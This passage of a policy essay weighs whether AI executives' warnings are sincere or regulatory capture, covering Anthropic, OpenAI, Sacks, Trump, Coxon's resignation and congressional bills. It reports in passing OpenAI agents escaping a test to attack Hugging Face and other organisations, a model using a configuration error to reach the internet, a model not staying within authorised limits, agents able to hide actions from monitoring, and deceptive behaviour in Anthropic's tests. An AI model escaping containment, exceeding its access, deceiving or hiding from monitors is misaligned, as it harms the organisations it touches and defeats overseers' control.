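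Scott Alexander supports a global AI pause but thinks that calling on careful companies and their staff to quit would make things worse if no global pause followed. He calls this strategy SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He argues that anyone who keeps building such a thing needs an extremely good reason.

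An executive could believe that AI is dangerous and still have a reason to build it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company stays in the race and 12% if it leaves. An executive who believes both numbers should keep building, even though he thinks the technology has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. So continuing to build doesn't prove that he is lying about the danger. But nobody can measure the 12%, and an executive who would lose billions by leaving has a strong incentive to believe it is higher than 10%. The mixed hypothesis predicts that executives will overestimate how much worse things would be without them.

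Musk is perhaps the clearest case. In March 2023, he both signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause and incorporated xAI.

The remedies executives propose don't always favor their companies. In September, Townhall objected that Amodei had proposed audits but not product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its sales grew. In November, he endorsed liability for carelessness. He may have been responding to his critics, but he could have ignored them if he wanted only rules that would cost Anthropic little.

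### Pauses and delays

Delaying a model costs money, so a delay might be better evidence of executives' motives than a speech. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at breaking into computers. The company paused some of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

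OpenAI paused training again that month after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

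These decisions don't help much in choosing between the hypotheses, because a purely commercial company would probably have paused too. A company whose software attacks other organisations has to stop and repair it, whatever its leaders think about extinction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might have sued. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. The pauses do show that safety can cost OpenAI money.

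Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is more informative, because no safety or security incident prompted it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei, reports this and says he called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has also let six METR researchers examine its new models since October, and now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

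These steps are a modest sacrifice, though. Anthropic's own waiting period is two weeks, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. An executive might hold back alone for two weeks and ask for a longer wait that also binds his competitors, whether he was sincere or thinking mainly of his market share. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models earlier in November and that its shares rose by 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors don't seem to have considered the delay disastrous.

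### What the US government did to Anthropic

In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* responded that a sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. Events in 2026 made this reply more convincing.

In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models. If Anthropic's warnings were meant to win this government's protection, they had failed badly, yet Amodei repeated them more forcefully three months later.

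A company's losses are evidence of sincerity only if it could have foreseen and avoided them. The February dispute qualifies, because Anthropic knew it was risking its government business and could have accepted the Pentagon's terms. But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it shows that Anthropic is willing to lose money over a principle, not that its leaders expect extinction. The June suspension is weaker evidence because the company did not choose it.

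This evidence partly supports Alexander's claim that a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb." But companies sometimes follow bad strategies for years, and this one might still pay off. Amodei published his legislative principles when Democrats, who are more willing to regulate, were weeks away from taking control of Congress.

### The evidence side by side

The table shows which hypothesis best predicts each piece of evidence.

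| Evidence | Best predicted by | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, Altman and Amodei took up the danger before they led AI companies | Sincere or mixed | Their beliefs may have changed since |
| Many researchers outside the companies are concerned | Sincere or mixed | Low response rate; indirect evidence about executives |
| Kokotajlo and Coxon risked equity | Sincere | They left and the executives stayed |
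| Most heads of the largest technology firms play the danger down | Sincere or mixed, but only slightly | Their companies have different interests |
| Altman wanted licences in 2023 and opposed them in 2025 | Mixed | He may simply say what suits his audience |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Mixed | A lone pause may achieve little |
| Executives who warn of extinction keep building | Mixed | Leaving might make the danger worse |
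| OpenAI paused training and shelved a model | None in particular | Any company would repair a faulty product |
| Anthropic delayed training without an incident | Sincere or mixed | The delay was short and may help its reputation |
| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Sincere or mixed | The dispute was not about extinction |

The purely cynical hypothesis looks very unlikely for Amodei. His concern is long-standing and fairly consistent, and he has sometimes accepted avoidable losses. The mixed hypothesis fits him better than the sincere one, mainly because Anthropic weakened its promise to pause where keeping it would have hurt the company most. Altman is harder to judge. He probably meant what he wrote in 2015, but his later positions have followed the politics of the moment so closely that his warnings alone are weak evidence of what he believes now.

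### What this evidence can't settle

An executive who was sincere in 2015 may not be sincere now. The listing made Anthropic's founders very rich, and nobody knows how that has affected their judgement. The money could matter even if they aren't lying, because a person with a financial interest can honestly come to believe that the world needs his company to win, and he will sound as convinced as someone who believes it without such an interest.

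A company can benefit from a sacrifice it makes for safety. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He does this to make competitors copy the practice, but Anthropic's caution also helps it hire. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, also sees a recruiting benefit. He calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the laboratories "recruit certain types of folks", as quoted in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. A sacrifice distinguishes a sincere executive from a cynical one only if it is larger than any benefit a cynic could expect from it, and six weeks of delay may not be large enough.

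Executives' motives matter most when nobody else can check their claims. If Amodei says that an unreleased model frightens him, the public has to decide how far to trust him, and his interests are a good reason for caution. Motives matter much less once outsiders can examine the systems themselves. The Straits Times reports that in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

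## How investors and the Trump administration use the argument against regulation

The people who accuse AI executives of exaggerating danger for profit also have interests of their own. Most of the prominent ones invest in technology or work for companies that benefit from light regulation, and since 2025 some have helped run American AI policy.

### From an investor's essay to a vice president's speech

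In June 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms. He applied Yandle's labels to the AI debate. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who hoped for "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that startups and open-source developers couldn't challenge. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms meant to restrain the biggest banks left them bigger.

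Andreessen also argued that the danger was imaginary because AI, being mathematics and code, has no will and can't decide to kill anyone. But software without a will can still do harm that nobody ordered. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a testing objective that people had set, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes, and they acted on their own once they got out of the test.

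That October, just before the first international AI safety summit, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued that regulatory capture would hurt open-source AI in particular. Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were therefore spreading fear of extinction, which had become "a weapon for lobbyists". LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", and that a handful of companies would control AI if they succeeded.

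A licensing requirement could be especially hard on developers who can't control what happens to their published models, so Ng and LeCun had identified a real way a safety rule could help OpenAI. They were less convincing about where the fear came from, since Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which hardly fits a scheme by large companies.

JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, made the argument both as a senator and as vice president. At a committee hearing in July 2024, he said that executives with an advantage in AI kept describing its dangers to Congress, and he worried about what Congress might do "under duress from the current incumbents". In February 2025, he told an AI summit in Paris that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

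Whether a safety rule protects leading AI companies from competition depends on the rule. The licence Altman proposed might well have protected OpenAI, while a law with a $500 million revenue threshold mostly spares OpenAI's smaller competitors. Vance raised the issue before California or New York had passed such a law, but his allies still argued afterwards that regulation protects the leading companies.

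### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people who build AI to a child who turns on the bedroom light, expecting the shape on the chair to be a pile of clothes, and finds that it is alive. He wrote that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied by accusing Anthropic of running a regulatory capture strategy "based on fearmongering". He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

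Amodei replied a week later that SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks before Sacks's attack, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, though only from its heavier duties. He added that Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of startups and had no reason to harm them. The first point is stronger, since a company can depend on startups that build on its models and still want to stop the few that might replace it.

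An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner repeated Sacks's accusation and added that Anthropic supports bans on exporting the chips AI data centres need. Those bans burden Anthropic's rivals in China, but they also reduce sales for Nvidia, which supplies AI companies more than it competes with them. The bans may also leave more chips for American startups to buy.

Trump adopted the argument about startups in a December 2025 order against state AI laws. He objected that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups" (Federal Register, 2025). He singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which a company can violate without developing frontier AI. His argument has some force against laws like Colorado's, but much less against SB 53.

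### The administration's own queue

White House officials disagreed in the spring of 2026 about Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds security flaws. Tech Policy Press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saw it as a national security emergency, while Sacks and his allies in venture capital thought it was a valuable American product that needed protection from the U.S. government.

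A draft order would have given the government 90 days to review a new frontier model. Officials rewrote it to forbid compulsory licensing, but Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory. Trump put off signing it. PPC Land cites a consultant who attributes the delay to objections from industry, including Sacks, who had left his White House post. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days.

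Sacks praised the order. In NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he says it does not create an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs, because it expressly forbids a new licensing requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

Ten days later the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. By the end of the month OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for official approval. Lee (2026) concluded from this, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, that Anthropic had not been a special case. In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

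OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had until 1 August to suggest edits to the draft, according to SmarterX, an AI training company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

This framework is probably a stronger reason to worry about regulatory capture than SB 53, because startups can't read its unpublished rules, which their largest competitors had a chance to edit. They can read SB 53 and see that most of it doesn't apply to them. The evidence still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because nobody has shown that those competitors asked for the secrecy or changed the text in their own favour.

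When Sacks complained in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", the government he had advised was already making companies wait. His complaint also differs somewhat from the regulatory capture claim, since a slow licensing office would delay Anthropic's models too. Fortune replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### From capture to conspiracy

Sacks had already blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after Coxon resigned, Sacks and the other hosts of the All-In podcast suggested instead that the panic was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election and competition from open-source AI. Trump put the danger of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking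 the panic. He then phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at the podcast's conference, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

The claim that political enemies invented the danger is much harder to test than a claim of regulatory capture. Anyone can check a capture claim by reading a bill and working out who would pay, but people who believe in a plot can count each new warning as more evidence of it. Trump was also inconsistent in calling the danger a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that in the same series of posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, though there would have been little to stop if the danger were a hoax.

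Trump and Sacks also disagreed about what the rules would do. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Two days later, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks saw the alarm as a scheme to benefit the largest companies. The same rule can't both bankrupt Anthropic and enrich it. If Trump is right, Amodei is asking for something that would ruin him, which is good evidence that he means what he says, but he has a financial motive for asking if Sacks is right.

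Trump did add the condition that the rules be "strongly implemented". Perhaps the executives ask for strict rules in public and expect their lobbyists to weaken them before anyone has to obey them. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels gives that idea some support. If so, the remedy would be to write and enforce strict rules, but neither Trump nor Sacks proposed that.

Conservative outlets often combined the two versions. In an extract posted by Welborn (2026), *AI Wizards Want to Govern the Muggles*, Breitbart's writers described a "cabal" of large companies that wanted Washington to hold down potential competitors. A commentary in The Daily Wire called Coxon's resignation "an op" and suggested that Anthropic wanted regulation because OpenAI's Astra had overtaken it. Karpf, writing about the same essay by Amodei, had complained that Anthropic was winning. If critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking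 regulatory capture whether it was ahead or behind, its position in the race is weak evidence for the accusation.

### Whether someone orchestrated Coxon's resignation

Sacks began his case on the podcast with the timing of The Wall Street Journal's story about Coxon. *Follow the Power*, from the pro-Sacks newsletter Amuse on X, reports that the story appeared at 7:46 p.m. on 8 September, 18 minutes before Coxon announced his resignation on X. Somebody had clearly briefed the newspaper, but sources often give newspapers stories in advance, and they don't need a public relations firm or a conspiracy to do so.

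Coxon's account had almost no history, yet three people who campaign for AI rules shared his post within 15 minutes. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Each organisation, or a close affiliate, had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. In The Daily Wire, the researcher Parker Thayer questions whether this was a coincidence.

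Tallinn gives to many groups that work on AI risk, so the odds that three chosen at random would all have the fund's money may be quite high. If the fund supported 70% of them, this would happen about a third of the time. The speed of the posts is better evidence that the three knew what was coming, and Kokotajlo might well have known, since he had advised Coxon beforehand. Even Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

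The most serious report came on 24 September from Pirate Wires, a publication on technology and politics whose founder has worked for the venture capital firm Founders Fund. It had a 9 September email in which the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book an interview for Coxon. Two people with direct knowledge also said the firm was working with him. DEY. represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and has worked with the institute he founded, which campaigns against building superintelligence. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, who considers talk of extinction a diversion.

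Coxon had denied any such help. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", he answered "Not at all". He later told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before he posted it, though he had asked about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) finds the distinction unconvincing, because Baier's question wasn't limited to the time before the post.

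RedState has a point, because if DEY. was already booking Coxon's interviews when he spoke to Baier, his answer was misleading at best. His statement to the Washington Post could still be true, since the email is from the day after he resigned. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) quotes Pirate Wires, one of whose sources said the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. That would mean the firm knew about the announcement before the public did, but the claim comes from a single unnamed person. Neither Coxon nor DEY. answered Pirate Wires' questions.

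Whistleblowers often have professional help. Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021, also had a public relations firm, but she had thousands of internal documents that people could check without trusting her. Coxon had no such documents, and when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners on safety, he said "No, not yet". His warning depends more on his word than Haugen's did, so a misleading answer on television damages him more.

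It gives much less support to the claim that Anthropic arranged the resignation to win favourable rules. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on the Wall Street Journal's story, says the company made no immediate comment when Coxon left. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger did respond, and that he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. A company about to sell shares would be unlikely to arrange such an admission. Coxon also said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

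Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, which makes the Daily Wire suspect that he was advertising AI. But a ban on better models would probably make those shares worth less.

The evidence therefore supports the smaller claim that people who already wanted strict AI rules helped Coxon reach a large audience and that he was not candid about their help. It doesn't show whether his warning is true.

### What the accusers stand to gain

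Critics who say Amodei exaggerates AI's dangers for commercial gain also have financial interests in AI. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz led a large investment in Mistral, the French open-model startup that lobbied for exemptions from the EU's AI Act. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and in November 2025 the New York Times counted at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI in his financial disclosures. He disputed the newspaper's claim that his government work benefited him.

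Meta had a less obvious interest while it was giving Llama away and LeCun was its chief AI scientist. It earns its money from advertising, so it loses little if good models are free, but OpenAI finds it harder to charge for what customers can get free. Meta therefore stood to gain by lowering the price of what its rivals sell, rather than by raising their costs.

Nvidia sells more chips if AI companies build faster, and open models could also make it less dependent on its largest customers. A few giant laboratories can bargain over prices or design their own chips, which thousands of smaller companies running open models can't do. Anthropic was hiring a chip design team in August, according to Nolan's newsletter. According to SmarterX, Nvidia has organised about 70 partners into an Open Secure AI Alliance. But it has also bought shares in Anthropic, so it isn't entirely on one side.

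This does not mean the accusers are insincere. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2019 LeCun argued in a co-written article that readers should not fear the Terminator. Both made these statements years before anyone proposed to license large language models. Like Altman and Amodei, they seem to have held their current views about the danger before those views became so useful to them.

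If Sacks's main concern was that rules would crush startups, SB 53 should have bothered him less than most AI laws, because its thresholds spare them. Yet he attacked Anthropic over state regulation two weeks after the governor signed the bill. He might correctly answer that thresholds can fall and that many other state bills have none. But investors in AI companies also have a simpler reason to oppose even a law that spares startups, since they hope their startups will become large.

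### Open competition as a safeguard

The accusers' best argument is that if advanced AI will be as powerful as Amodei says, it is dangerous for a few companies, or a government that controls them, to decide who may use it. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. LeCun worried about a small number of companies controlling AI. The Daily Wire argues that AI models will almost certainly replace search engines, so whoever runs the only permitted models will decide what people can find out. Progressives would have the same reason to worry if Musk owned those models.

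Publishing a model's weights is a strong protection against this, because nobody can take the copies back. The government was able to force Anthropic to suspend its models in June 2026 because the company runs them itself, but it could not have suspended a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. People who mainly fear concentrated power value open weights for this reason, and people who fear that a model will help build a biological weapon consider them dangerous for the same reason.

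Open weights do more to spread access to existing models than the power to build new ones. Someone still has to pay for training, and companies that give models away can stop doing so. A startup with free access to an older model can do little to limit the power of a company that owns the next one.

Supporters of open models also argue that openness helps defenders. In June Anthropic gave another 150 organisations access to Mythos, but a town's water company not on the list has to wait while Anthropic decides who gets protected. With an open model, its engineers could immediately search their own systems for flaws without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

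But attackers would get the model at the same time. Suppose it can find a thousand serious flaws in common software, and the makers need 60 days to fix them. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, attackers have 60 days to use those flaws. If it gives the model to the makers first and publishes two months later, most of the flaws will have been fixed, although many users will not have installed the repairs. For software, a temporary restriction followed by wide release may therefore be better than immediate release or permanent restriction. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a security patch.

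### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump brought the two sides together at the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI signed his Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Nvidia and Meta, along with Google and xAI. The companies promised internal safety monitoring and independent outside reviews. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

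The accord is voluntary and can't keep a startup out of the market, so it is a poor example of capture in the strict sense. It also gives the public little protection if a company breaks its promise. That weakness could itself be a sign of capture if the industry pushed for it. Four of the six signatories had opposed SB 1047 or a general slowdown, but Trump had his own reasons for refusing to regulate and may not have needed persuading.

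The following Sunday, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vance. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as a member, so the head of the agency investigating OpenAI and Anthropic also helps coordinate policy towards them. Another member, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

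The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Under its charter, it must plan for threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition", as quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. This makes an argument from Andreessen's essay an instruction to the government. The wording covers companies that use rules to restrict competition, but not those that use their influence to avoid rules.

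The task force's members want different things, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes its job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Bessent had treated Mythos as an emergency in the spring. In October, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, he called the AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and said that the people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility. He may believe that the danger from hackers is real but not the danger of extinction.

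By mid-October the task force was telling laboratories to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November its members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents, and how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. The administration still had not made reporting mandatory, according to IBTimes UK. The law that protects companies when they voluntarily share such information was due to lapse in early December.

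## Where left and right have joined to restrain AI companies

Sacks and Trump distrust the AI executives who ask for regulation and conclude that there should be very little of it, but other politicians who share that distrust want to restrain the executives. On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump called the danger a hoax, Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at a Washington conference called the Pro-Human Assembly. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people filled the room, and that the event also drew film stars, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, organised the conference.

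Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party and send Chinese nationals in American laboratories home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). They agreed mainly about who was to blame. In terms Sanders could have used, Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

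### What worries them most

Few of these politicians first took up AI because of the risk of extinction. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, became interested in AI through her work on children's safety online and her concern for musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote the Kids Online Safety Act with her.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. He and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report how AI affects hiring and layoffs. In September he turned to frontier models as well, opening an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

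Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Many voters blame data centres for their electricity bills, but in February Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quoted Sanders as saying that the question "goes beyond electric rates" to who will control the technology, and he named Musk and Jeff Bezos. By September he was also warning that AI might escape human control.

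Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, distrusts billionaires and is concerned about AI safety. He is the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *AI+ Government* (25 September 2026) describes a letter in which he proposed a binding treaty with China and international inspections. Bannon's position is less clear. "We're not doomers," he told the assembly, and he spent much of his speech on China and the arrogance of technology leaders. But Republic World's *Tech Leaders Urge AI Oversight As Washington Divides On Regulation* reports that he also called the moment "a hinge in history", and he had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence the year before.

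These differences bear on the capture claim. If executives had frightened Congress into wanting rules, we would expect the leading advocates of rules to talk mostly about catastrophe. But most of these politicians had other reasons, and several had pursued those concerns for years. The executives' warnings did help, though. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that their September warnings revived existing bills.

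### The 99 to 1 vote

The alliance's greatest success came in the summer of 2025, when Republican leaders tried to use Trump's budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In June, 17 Republican governors wrote to House and Senate leaders to object, according to Common Dreams' *Does Swarm of Lobbyists at Governors Summit Help Explain Democrats' Silence*.

Blackburn first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort in the Senate. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices. Bannon and others attacked it, and child safety groups thought the exemptions too weak. Blackburn withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium altogether. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, opposed.

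Not all 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. The vote shows only that at least four Republicans were willing to break with their leaders.

Republican leaders then tried to add a ten-year moratorium to the annual defence bill, and that failed too. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, compared the repeated attempts to *Night of the Living Dead* in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. In December 2025, the administration turned to an executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold federal money from those states.

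Several Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, had opposed the order. Democratic governors mostly kept quiet. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI and Meta had sent lobbyists to the Democratic governors' annual meeting in Phoenix a few days earlier. The timing suggests that lobbying may have contributed to their silence, but governors competing for data centres had their own reasons to avoid conflict with the industry.

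### Why blocking is easier than agreeing

Groups that want different rules can join to block a proposal they both dislike, but they may struggle to pass a law together. Suppose 40 of 100 senators want a federal licence for powerful models, 35 want to protect children and leave everything else to the states, and 25 want no rules. The first two groups would both vote against a ban on state AI laws, which would lose 75 to 25. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither group could pass its own plan alone. They would have to compromise, and the 35 may dislike a federal licence almost as much as the ban.

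How much such an alliance can restrain AI companies depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. In 2025, blocking the moratorium restrained the companies because it kept state laws in force. But there are no federal rules on frontier models to preserve, so an alliance that can only block bills leaves companies as free as before in that area. Sacks would be content with the lack of new federal rules, which he opposes, but he also wants to get rid of the state laws.

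A statement of principle can also hold such an alliance together by leaving out what its members would argue about. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI researchers Hinton and Bengio, but not the heads of the leading AI companies.

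The statement is very short. It doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, how to tell when scientists agree, or what to do about China. Signing it therefore committed Bannon and Rice to very little beyond shared opposition, and their signatures are only moderate evidence that they could support the same law.

### From a statement to a bill

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have tried to write such a law. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and presented it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across many fields or could overthrow the government. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies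 could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

Both sponsors are on the left, so the bill is not yet a shared proposal, despite the broad agreement on the statement. A few people in the industry endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

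The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or help design a biological weapon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Anthropic has already found deceptive behaviour in tests of its models, so the ban could apply to products that businesses use now, depending on how the new department interpreted the wording.

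Developers would also have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one. This is much like the licence Altman asked for in 2023, and it could protect Anthropic and OpenAI in the same way. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the two companies might be able to keep selling their existing models. The sponsors clearly don't intend to help them, and both would lose a great deal if they couldn't improve their models, but the rule could still hurt their challengers at least as much.

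A moratorium on new data centres has a similar problem. Existing data centres would keep running while demand for computing power grew, so their owners could charge startups more to rent it. The moratorium would also hurt companies with large expansion plans, including Anthropic, so its net effect on competition is hard to predict.

### Bills with narrower aims

Hawley and Blumenthal have been the most persistent pair. In 2023 they proposed a framework for an independent body to license advanced AI. In July 2025 they introduced a bill to let people sue companies that train AI on their work or personal data without consent, and that October they introduced another to keep AI companions away from minors. Their main bill on catastrophic risk, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a Department of Energy programme to test advanced systems and require developers to take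 part before releasing one.

In September 2026 the two senators asked the leaders of Congress for a vote on that bill. In their letter, which Solender obtained, they argued that recent attacks by agents had removed any doubt about the danger to computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". People who fear losing control of AI and people who don't trust OpenAI to evaluate its own models can both support government testing.

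The table gives the main bills of 2025 and 2026 and how far they had got when last reported.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require federal testing before release | Awaiting a vote, September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Let the government order a shutdown in an emergency | Introduced July 2026; awaiting a vote in September |
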